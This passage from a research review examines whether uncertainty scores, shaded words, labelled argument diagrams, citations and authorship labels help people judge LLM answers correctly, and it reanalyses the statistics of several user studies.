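If a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its uncertainty is 40%. Multiplying the probabilities would give the word a probability of 0.216, or an uncertainty of 78%. Averaging stops long words from turning dark red merely because they have more pieces.

The researchers compared the three marks on each question and discussed any that clearly conflicted, such as low overall uncertainty for an answer whose points were all marked highly uncertain. They did not select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to test the kind of signal current systems provide.

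### How people judged the answers

The table gives the main results. d′ and c are calculated from the agreement rates for right and wrong answers. The figures for overall agreement and correct final answers are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and questions, so they don't exactly match the averages of the other rows.

| | No mark | Overall score | Shaded words | Labelled points |
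|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 67.4% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 66.9% |
| Agreed with its right answers | 82.0% | 76.8% | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| Agreed with its wrong answers | 47.2% | 56.3% | 58.3% | 50.6% |
| Final answers correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| c | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.69 | −0.46 |

Shading words was the only marking that significantly changed overall agreement. It raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, so c fell while d′ stayed almost the same. But in the car search, red and green highlighting prompted people to check. The shading may have failed to do this because it covered two paragraphs of medical argument instead of a few decisive numbers. Some participants said it showed them what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

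None of the three marks significantly changed accuracy, and none had a higher d′ than the plain answers. The overall score had the lowest d′, but this may be due to chance, because the margin of error on a difference between two of these values would be about 0.4 even if every judgement were independent. The paper's statistical model gives slightly different agreement rates, which lead to d′ values of 0.90 for plain answers, 0.60 for the overall score, 1.02 for shaded words and 0.87 for labelled points.

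Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant interaction between the type of mark and whether the AI was correct, so they had no firm evidence that any mark changed agreement with right answers differently from agreement with wrong ones. They describe running this test only on the three groups that saw marks, so it may not show how those groups compare with people who saw none.

Participants also rated their confidence in each AI answer from 1 to 5. Without marks, they gave right answers an average of 4.20 and wrong ones 2.80, a gap of 1.40 points. The gap was 0.96 with shaded words, 0.82 with an overall score and 0.57 with labelled points. People therefore distinguished less sharply between right and wrong answers when they saw a mark, although the paper does not report a direct test of this difference. They may have based their ratings partly on the scores they saw.

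### A useful score that did not help

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks may have failed because LLMs are often overconfident. This explanation does not fit the overall scores well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had scores of 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairings of these wrong and right answers. There are too few questions to judge how well the method works in general, but the scores did give these participants a useful signal.

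People shown an overall score apparently used it to decide when to look further. They reported relying on an internet search for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, a significant difference. One participant wrote of having to "really dig" when the uncertainty was around 50%. The group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

If an answer to a yes-or-no question is labelled 87% uncertain, and that number is a sound probability, the opposite answer is right 87% of the time. A reader who searches for more information and finds nothing useful should therefore choose the opposite answer. That is an odd thing to expect of someone who has just read two confident paragraphs in favour of the first answer. Several participants also complained that they did not know how the system had produced its numbers, which would make them reluctant to reject the text's answer because of a percentage.

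The questions were also hard to check. Some links were broken or irrelevant. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

### Why people checked less with labelled points

People shown labelled points opened fewer links than people shown no marks (31.8% against 55.7%) and ran fewer web searches (24.7% against 34.2%). Both differences were statistically significant. People shown labelled points also said more often that they based their decision on the AI's answer (74.3% against 67.5%). Neither of the other marks significantly reduced checking.

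The exact size of the drop in link opening is doubtful. The paper treats opening a link as a yes-or-no outcome for each question, but one of its detailed results has a confidence interval of 67% to 103%, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Some of the figures may therefore be average numbers of clicks rather than shares. The drop in searches is more certain, and participants' comments also suggest that people with labelled points checked less. Twelve of them explained why they had not verified answers, compared with five people who saw an overall score and four who saw shaded words.

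Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people may have searched less because the diagram let them judge the reasoning on the page. The pattern of searches gives this some support. People with labelled points searched on 33.9% of wrong answers but 15.7% of right ones. People without marks searched on 34.2% of answers overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong. The reduction therefore seems to have been mostly in searches on right answers, where a search was least needed.

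The less favourable explanation is that the diagram gave people a false sense of security, because a diagram full of claims and percentages may look as if somebody has already checked the answer. Some participants' reasons for not verifying fit this explanation. They said, for example, that they trusted the AI or that it had summarised all the important information. But if the diagram had simply reassured people, they should also have accepted more wrong answers and felt surer of their decisions. Agreement with wrong answers was only 3 points higher than without marks, and people's confidence in their own answers was significantly lower (3.96 out of 5, against 4.25).

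Participants' confidence in the AI would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper's figures conflict. In the main analysis, confidence was lowest with labelled points (3.44) and did not differ significantly between groups. In a later exploratory analysis, it was highest with labelled points (3.52) and lowest without marks (3.24).

The favourable explanation also has a weakness. If the diagram helped people judge the answers better, they should have decided more accurately or faster, but neither accuracy nor time differed significantly. They seem to have spent about as long on the diagram as others spent on links and searches, and to have gained about as much from it. These questions were so hard to check that matching the gain from links and searches is a low standard.

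The loss could be much larger where opening a link reliably shows whether an answer is right. Suppose that it always did, and that people who opened no links accepted half of the wrong answers. At the reported rates of link opening, people without marks would accept about 22% of wrong answers, and people with labelled points about 34%. The real difference would be smaller if people still opened links for the answers that most needed checking.

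### Objections that were missing from the text

Labelled points should help most when an answer contains a reason to doubt it, such as clause 3 in the tenant's case. Three of the four wrong answers in this experiment contained no such reason, only arguments in favour of their conclusions. The fourth claimed that Benadryl, an antihistamine, contains no more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a steroid nasal spray. It introduced an objection with "one could argue" but then used it to support the same conclusion.

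Two of the right answers raised real exceptions. A bacterial infection on top of jock itch might cause a fever, and the chickenpox vaccine can leave a weakened virus in the body that later causes shingles. If the labels followed the text, readers saw better objections to right answers than to wrong ones, and dividing a one-sided answer into points does not add the point it left out.

As with the coloured facts, a point can be true without establishing the claim. One answer wrongly stated that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone for acne. Its main argument was that the drug reduces androgens, hormones that contribute to acne. This helps explain why a doctor might prescribe the drug, but it isn't evidence that the FDA approved it for that use. A low uncertainty score on that point would be accurate, but a reader could easily assume it also applied to the claim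 above. The better clue was in the list of sources, where one title called the use of spironolactone for acne "off-label", meaning outside what the regulator has approved.

This may be why the interactive layout iGraph, described in the last section, gave better results. Its users had to find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning shown on the screen, whereas the medical questions depended on facts from outside the answer, such as the order in which a regulator approved two uses of a drug. A clear layout can help people follow an argument without helping them judge whether its facts are true.

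Readers may also examine the points too little. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people noticed errors inserted into a model's displayed reasoning. People who agreed with the model's conclusion detected fewer errors and still reported high trust in reasoning whose flaws they had missed. They were poor at noticing omitted steps, perhaps because readers automatically fill in unstated premises, as they do in everyday argument. A labelled layout might expose such gaps if it had an empty space for each missing premise, but a diagram built from the model's text shows only the premises in that text.

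### What the comparison cannot separate

Unlike the plain answers, the labelled points came in a diagram, with labels for support and attack and a separate score for each point. The researchers also produced the scores in different ways for different marks. Either the diagram alone or the scores alone might have led people to search less.

Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail needs its own scoring method and display, and that using one method for all three would have produced marks unlike those in real systems. That is a good reason if the aim is to compare complete designs. To measure the effect of the labels alone, researchers would need to show some groups the same points without scores, and others the same scores beside sentences in a normal paragraph.

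### When reasoning appears and how sure it sounds

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied when people saw an AI's reasoning. The study gave 68 people short factual questions with the AI's answer and its step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning appeared with the answer for 23 people, after a short delay for 22, and only when they pressed a button for the other 23. Each person saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. Within each set of three, the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

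| | Share of answers people accepted |
|---|---|
| Reasoning shown with the answer | 89% |
| Reasoning shown after a delay | 95% |
| Reasoning shown on request | 88% |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |

Timing had no significant effect on acceptance, trust or confidence, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The sentence about certainty significantly affected all three, even though it came at the end of both sound and flawed reasoning. People who accept more answers because of such a sentence are responding to its tone, so the change is a response bias unless the model's answers are more accurate when they sound more certain.

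An answer with flawed reasoning could still be correct here. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the AI correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed version of its reasoning places Miami in California. Someone who rejected the answer because of that reasoning would be rejecting a correct statement, so the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning does not measure how well people caught wrong answers. Rejecting the answer would still often be sensible with an unfamiliar question, since bad reasoning is a reason to suspect the conclusion.

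When asked what would help, participants said they wanted reasoning in separate steps so that they could see where bad information came in. Some also wanted a summary they could expand. The labelled diagram is fairly close to what they described, but people who used it on medical questions were no better at judging the answers than people who read plain text. The timing experiment cannot show whether displaying reasoning helps at all, because every group's answers included some.

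### Headings for and against an answer

The closest test of labelled sections in ordinary text is the experiment by Palod and colleagues on hard science and mathematics problems. For the two-sided explanation, a second model wrote up to 250 words under each of two fixed headings, "Reasons why this answer might be correct" and "Reasons why this answer might be incorrect".

People who read the model's raw reasoning trace, which had no such headings, told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read the two-sided explanation. They accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.57, against 0.54 for the two-sided explanation. A summary of the trace gave about 0.39. People with the trace accepted more answers of both kinds (c was about −0.39, against −0.19 for the two-sided explanation), so the headings may have made readers more cautious without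 improving their ability to tell right from wrong. The groups were small, so even this is uncertain.

Both headings appeared on every answer, so they could not show which answers were wrong. Only the text beneath them could, and the model had to write objections whether or not it had found a mistake. For one correct answer about an integral, most of the objections described slips that somebody might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would have changed the result. A reader who could not do the calculation could not tell whether this slip had occurred.

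How useful the objections were seems to have depended on what the reader already knew. The table shows how often people judged the AI's answer correctly, grouped by how well they thought they could solve the problem themselves.

| | Answer only | Reasoning trace | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
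| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People with partial knowledge did best with arguments on both sides, perhaps because they could recognise a good objection. People who said they knew the answer did worst with these arguments, and some may have abandoned a sound judgement because of invented objections. However, only a small part of each group said they knew the answer, so the percentages for these people are based on few responses.

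People judged answers less accurately when they thought the reasoning trace had helped them. When they said it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. The two-sided explanation showed the opposite pattern, with people judging 64% correctly when they found it helpful and 51% when they did not. Its objections may have given people something to weigh, whereas a trace that was easy to follow mostly persuaded them.

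This experiment does not isolate the effect of headings either. The two-sided explanation contained objections that the one-sided explanation lacked, and it could be twice as long. To test only the effect of headings, researchers would have to show the same arguments with and without headings.

### What tidy formatting does to trust

Headings and numbered points also make an answer look tidy, which some people take as a sign that it is reliable. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) observed 16 people using LLMs to get help with software. Fourteen assumed that one of the assistants was right because its reply was well formatted. One participant trusted it for its specific, step-by-step directions. Another kept trusting ChatGPT after it sent them to a menu option that did not exist. The study did not compare the same instructions with and without formatting, so it does not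 measure how much formatting affected participants' trust.

Dividing an answer does not always increase trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks answers about research papers into claims and sets each beside its evidence. The 26 participants used both this interface and a plain one. They trusted the LLM significantly less when using the divided interface, but their reliance on its answers and their confidence did not change significantly. *PaperTrail* suggests that some people gained trust because they could verify claims while others lost it when they saw errors, which would leave little change on average.

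People prefer different structures. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), 50 people chose the most helpful of several layouts for a model's reasoning. Thirteen preferred a plan followed by its solution, 11 preferred ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and another 11 preferred a problem broken into smaller ones, so the lead was too small to justify choosing one of these layouts over the others. Only three people chose the answer without reasoning.

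### Sections such as "known", "inferred" and "unsure"

None of the experiments described so far tested an answer divided under fixed headings such as "known", "inferred" and "unsure". Their results do not transfer easily to this format because the headings mix confidence tags ("unsure") with provenance labels ("inferred"), and "known" could be either. The tenant's moving date might belong under both "inferred" and "unsure", but the model would have to pick one.

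Sorting an answer this way also separates statements that depend on each other. If the notice period is under "known" and the moving date under "inferred", the tenant has to reconnect them to see how the model reached its conclusion. The format might suit a list of separate facts better than an argument.

A direct test could show people the same statements without headings, under headings that follow the model's confidence, and under headings assigned at random. The random version matters because Kim and colleagues found that people made better judgements even when hedges were placed at random. If random headings worked as well as informative ones, the benefit would come from general caution rather than from sorting the statements by confidence. The researchers would also need to count the wrong statements under "known", because readers would have the least reason to check those.

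## Citations attached to statements

The medical questions in the last section were hard partly because the answer didn't contain the facts needed to settle them. A citation is a source label that points to such facts, usually a small bracketed number that links to a web page.

The results of two experiments published in 2025 seem to conflict. In one, citations raised trust even when they were irrelevant, and in the other, they helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

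### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to type in ten questions of their own on any subject. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the mouse passed over it.

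For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer, so the pages were relevant but were not ChatGPT's source for it. For others, the addresses were random ones from earlier participants' questions.

| Citations per answer | Average trust | People who checked at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 (58%) |

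Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but no higher with five than with one. The gain of about 0.4 points is small, roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their regression, trust was 0.39 points higher when an answer had citations and 0.27 points lower when the citations were random. At face value, trust was therefore only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Their direct comparison covers only random citations that people had checked. Average trust in those answers was 7.55, no higher than in answers without citations.

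The penalty for random citations is doubtful. Relevant and random citations looked identical until someone moved the mouse over them, so they should have affected trust equally when nobody looked. People looked at citations for only about 10% of the answers that had them. To lower average trust by 0.27 points, seeing a random address would have had to lower trust in each checked answer by nearly 3 points, and the average of 7.55 is far too high for that. Some of the penalty may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups. Each person gave about ten ratings, which were probably similar to one another, but the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent.

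The much larger experiment by Li and Aral also found that references raised trust in AI search answers, and that faulty references raised it as much as valid ones. But in seven of the nine answers, the faulty version had only one bad reference, and the other two answers had faulty references in both versions. The result therefore shows that one bad reference among several did not noticeably reduce trust. An answer with only bad references might have been trusted less.

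### Why checkers may have trusted less

Ding and colleagues also found that people trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. They counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over its number to see the address, even without opening the page. Some of these checks may have been accidental, particularly in answers with five citations. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once.

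The lower trust may have come before the checking. Someone who finds an answer dubious has a reason to check its source and would have rated it low anyway. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they treat trust as a willingness not to monitor somebody. Their regression also uses trust to predict checking.

Men, liberals and people living in cities checked more often. If careful people both check more and give lower ratings, checking will be correlated with lower ratings even if it has no effect on them.

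After people checked a random citation, their trust in the next answers did not fall significantly, which counts against the idea that checking destroyed trust in the system. They may not have recognised that the citation was irrelevant, or may not have held it against the chatbot. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by opening the source automatically for half of the answers.

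The study by Ding and colleagues could not show whether citations improve people's judgement, because participants asked their own questions and the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong.

### Citations and correct decisions

The second experiment, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), did score the answers. 308 people answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. For example, one question asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats: with an explanation, with links to three sources, with both, and with neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

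The d′ and c values below are calculated from the agreement rates.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |
| Rated quality of justification for wrong answers (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

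Without explanations or sources, d′ is negative because people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources shown without an explanation instead raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This increased d′ by about 0.49 and barely changed c. The margin of error on such a difference is roughly 0.3, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With an explanation, sources raised d′ by about 0.27, but this gain is less certain.

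The improvement started from a very low level. With sources alone, people were right on about 53% of questions, hardly better than guessing, and they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues found that three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions occurred naturally, and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

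### How both results can be true

The two experiments measured different things. In the second, when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 and their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. But they agreed with Theta less often. Researchers who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources made wrong answers more convincing.

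The sources also differed in quality. Ding and colleagues showed many people irrelevant web addresses, while Kim and colleagues used real pages that were relevant to the question and generally accurate. These pages may still not have been the best for exposing an error, because the researchers found them by asking an AI search engine why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They then chose three of its sources at random, so a participant could open all three and not find the fact that settled the question.

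In the second experiment, people had more reason to check the sources because they had to choose an answer that could be right or wrong. They opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had sources. Here is how often their final answers were correct when they opened a source and when they didn't.

| | No sources shown | Sources shown, none opened | At least one source opened |
|---|---|---|---|
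| Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

People who opened a source did better in both cases, but they chose to open it, so this has the same weakness as the comparison between checkers and non-checkers in the trust experiment. They also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes, against 1.1) and may have been more careful in general.

People also seem to have rejected wrong answers slightly more often when sources were shown but not opened. Across answers with and without explanations, sources increased correct rejections of wrong answers by about 8 points. Roughly 4.4 of those points came from the quarter of cases where people opened a source (25% × 17.5 points), and 3.5 from the rest (75% × 4.7 points). People who didn't open a source can't have learned from it that Theta was wrong, so the 3.5 points may be chance, or these people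 may already have been surer of the right answer.

Citations therefore help only if the reader opens the cited page, the page reveals the error, and the reader acts on it. The bracketed number alone is enough to affect trust. If users seldom open sources, or the sources are poor, the effect on trust could easily outweigh the benefit. Neither experiment shows which effect is larger in ordinary use.

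The best format also depends on how accurate the system is. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they had sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. At the rates in the experiment, if more than about 57% of Theta's answers had been right, people would have made more correct decisions with sources and an explanation than with sources alone. As with the coloured facts in arithmetic problems, much of that advantage would come from people accepting more answers, both right and wrong.

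### Coloured marks on quotations

One way to get people to look at sources is to mark the citations that most need checking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested this with 26 creative professionals, including filmmakers, journalists and game designers. The participants spent 20 minutes with each of two versions of a tool, developing story ideas about climate with an LLM that quoted from 162 research documents. Both versions had numbered citation badges that opened the source, and the second also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red. Clicking the underlined text opened the document at the quoted passage.

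The system searched the source for the quotation and scored how closely the words matched. The colours depended on this score, not on the LLM's confidence. Green meant a strong match (0.8 or more out of 1), yellow a partial one and red a weak one (below 0.4).

The researchers later checked all 84 quotations, out of 1,340, that scored below 0.8 and confirmed that 79 were wrong. The LLM had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. A yellow or red line therefore had a positive predictive value of 94%, far better than that of most alarms described earlier. The check compares two strings of text, which is much easier than judging whether a claim is true.

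| Average per person | Badges only | Badges and colours |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse hovers over citations | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Documents opened for under 30 seconds | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Documents opened for 30 seconds or more | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

People hovered significantly more in the second version, but 95% of those hovers were over the coloured quotations, which did not respond to the mouse in the first version. Hovers over the badges fell from about 3.5 to just over one per person. People did not open significantly more documents in total, but they took significantly more brief looks.

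Comparing quotations within the second version gives better evidence that the colours directed attention. People hovered over low-confidence quotations 3.2 times each on average and over high-confidence ones 0.9 times. The low-confidence quotations were mostly wrong, so they were the right ones to check more often.

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed errors or removed them from their scripts, so it is unknown whether the added attention improved the work. Trust rose significantly, but that could be because people saw a lot of green. Green means only that the words appear in the document, and a genuine quotation can be out of date or irrelevant to the sentence it accompanies. One participant found the system's answers about hydrogen misleading, and another complained of outdated sources.

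Besides differing in colour, the second version let people jump to the exact passage and explore a diagram of the documents. Few used the diagram, but the direct links alone may have encouraged people to look quickly at the sources.

### How often people open sources

The answer varies greatly with the task, and partly with what researchers count.

| Study | What people were doing | How often they looked |
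|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rating answers to their own questions | Hovered over a citation on 10% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | Choosing the right answer to a hard question | Opened a source on 26% of answers |
| Kim and colleagues, observed sessions | Similar questions, thinking aloud to a researcher | Checked sources in 64% of tasks that had them |
| Xu and colleagues | Developing story ideas for 20 minutes | Opened 1.8 to 2.6 documents per person |

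People differed widely in how often they opened sources. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants (61%) never opened one, while 45 opened at least one on all four answers that had them. The high rate in the observed sessions comes from only 16 people, who knew they were being watched and often asked ChatGPT for sources themselves. The medical-question study described earlier reported more link opening than the main experiment, but its figures may count clicks.

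The layout of citations affects how often people hover over them more than how often they open them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to use an AI search tool to help them write a short essay on a controversial question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. One group saw no sources, and the other four saw them in different layouts.

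| Where the source details appeared | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| In a list that people had to expand | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| In a card that appeared on hovering | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| In a list below the answer | 26.7 | Infrequent |
| In a sidebar level with the citation | 24.0 | Infrequent |

Most participants opened no sources, even though they were told to use credible and accurate information. They sent nearly five queries each on average, so even the layout with the most clicks had only about one click for every five or six answers. The hover card had the fewest clicks, perhaps because its title and short extract satisfied people's curiosity. Reading only the extract saves time, but an extract that looks relevant may leave out the sentence that contradicts the answer.

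Visible sources may also persuade people who don't read them. Showing sources in a sidebar changed people's agreement with the claim they were writing about more than showing no sources did. The other layouts had no significant effect. This is one positive result among many comparisons, and the experiment did not test whether the change was justified.

In everyday use, people appear to open sources even less often. *User First Intelligence* (2026), in a review of research on AI search, reports that people click less when a search page shows an AI summary and rarely click on the summary's sources. Detailed public evidence is scarce. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can experiment with the design of their live services, and they are unlikely to publish the results.

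If people rarely open sources, they will get little of the benefit measured in the laboratory. Suppose they opened a source on 5% of wrong answers instead of 25%, and each opening helped as much as it seemed to in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Opening sources would then raise the share of wrong answers they reject by less than 1 percentage point.

### How often the source supports the statement

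A reader who does open the cited page may find that it doesn't support the statement. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely, even for the same product. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above many of its search results. Xu and Iqbal (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected these summaries for 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and divided them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims.

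*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a much worse result for 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions. Of the 12,175 statements that had a citation directly attached and could be assessed, the cited text supported only 47.1%. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The support rate was slightly lower for more complex questions (46.3%, against 52.2% for the simplest) and did not improve steadily with medical risk.

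Differences in subject matter and in how the text was divided and judged may explain some of the gap between the two audits. The medical audit relied on an automated checker, which can misjudge whether a passage supports a statement.

Another likely reason is that the audits looked for support in different places. The medical audit checked each statement against the text cited for it, whereas Xu and Iqbal describe the failures they found as claims that "the cited pages" did not support. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a substantial share of chatbots' claims are supported by a different source cited elsewhere in the same answer, and that others are supported by search results the chatbot retrieved but did not cite. A reader who follows the link attached to such a claim will not find the evidence for it.

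Tools that write long research reports have a similar problem. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested several of them and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, depending on the system. Newer systems may do better.

People who judge a citation by the name of the website will not avoid these failures. Xu and Iqbal found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary results beside them, but that the quality of a source had little to do with whether it supported the claim. The source itself may also be unreliable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers on politics, health and the environment from four AI search engines, and those with in-text citations averaged nine each. According to *User First Intelligence*, a detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources in that study as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and a page written by AI can be accurate, but a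 reader who opens such a page may be checking one LLM's claim against another's.

A statement without support from its source isn't necessarily false. How much a failed check should worry the reader depends on how good the system's citations usually are. Suppose 10% of a system's statements are wrong, and the cited source fails to support nine out of ten of those. Then

P(wrong given no support) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (share of all statements without support)

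If 53% of statements lack support, as in the medical audit, an unsupported statement has only a 17% chance of being wrong. If 11% lack support, as in the audit of trending searches, the chance is 82%. When citations are poor, a reader who opens a link and finds no support for a statement still has little reason to reject it.

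## Labels that say who or what produced a statement

The citations in the last section gave readers a page to check. Other provenance labels describe where a text came from. A reader may want to know whether a person or an AI wrote it, or what a particular statement is based on, such as a document, a chain of reasoning or the model's memory.

The tenant who asks a chatbot about her lease already knows that an AI wrote the answer. She needs to know which sentences come from the lease, and an AI label wouldn't show her that because it would apply to the whole answer. Research on author labels mostly uses news stories, reviews and comments, because readers often don't know who wrote them.

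### Fallacies under human and AI labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether the author named on a label affects how well people notice bad reasoning. They showed 505 American adults 32 comments each on news stories about fairly neutral topics, such as digital rights and the environment. Half of the comments contained one of eight common fallacies. One argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Participants rated the logical accuracy of each comment from 1 to 5, and their confidence in that rating. At the end they rated their trust in the commenter.

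The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 100. One group learned nothing about the author. The other four were each told a different source for all the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. People had actually written all the comments with AI assistance.

| Author on the label | Rating of sound comments | Rating of comments with a fallacy | Difference | Trust in the commenter |
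|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |

Sound comments scored about the same in every group. Fallacious comments scored nearly a point higher when they were labelled as written mainly by a human, a statistically significant increase. This label cut the difference in ratings between sound and fallacious comments by more than two-thirds. If it had only made people readier to accept whatever they read, the ratings of sound comments would have risen too.

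The earlier argument that a constant warning leaves discrimination unchanged depends on people still reading the same way. Here, the two groups with a human as main author finished in about 25 minutes on average, against 28, so they may have read less carefully. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as people relying on the label instead of weighing the argument. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the pattern of ratings.

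Participants were about equally confident under every label, so those in these groups had little sense that they were missing anything. The results for logical accuracy and trust also held among the 415 people who correctly remembered which label they had seen.

Compared with no label, the AI label did not significantly change how people rated fallacious comments. The label "human with AI assistance" was one of two that made people worse at spotting fallacies, even though it described the comments accurately, which is awkward for advocates of disclosure. Participants took it to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and took "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined ideas from AI.

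Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The label made no significant difference to how any of the models rated the comments, so they were better than people at ignoring it. But their ratings distinguished less between sound and fallacious comments. Without a label, the models' ratings of the two differed by 0.74 to 1.34 points, compared with 1.47 points for people.

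The experiment concerns reasoning, and a fallacious comment can still reach a true conclusion. Participants had read a short introduction to fallacies, and half the comments they saw contained one, so they were probably more alert than people usually are online. Each participant saw only one label throughout, whereas a real website would have an AI label on some comments and not on others. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. The lack of a mixture may explain why the AI label changed so little in this experiment.

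### Lower belief in true and false text alike

According to the summary in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines as less accurate when a label said they were AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a human had written them. Altay and Gilardi think this is because readers assume the AI produced the headlines without human help. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar drop in perceived accuracy, with limited broader effects. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

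The effect of these labels varies with the material. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment on health content in which labels had no significant overall effect, and another in which they reduced belief in misleading AI-generated image posts. Gallegos and colleagues (2026), whom Nahar and colleagues cite, found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Like a standing warning, a label that lowers people's belief in both true and false text doesn't help them tell the two apart.

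The best defence of an author label is that AI text may be less accurate, in which case distrusting it is reasonable. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) provides some support for this. It reports at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of 100 newspaper articles that a detector classed as AI-generated and in 5% of 100 classed as human-written.

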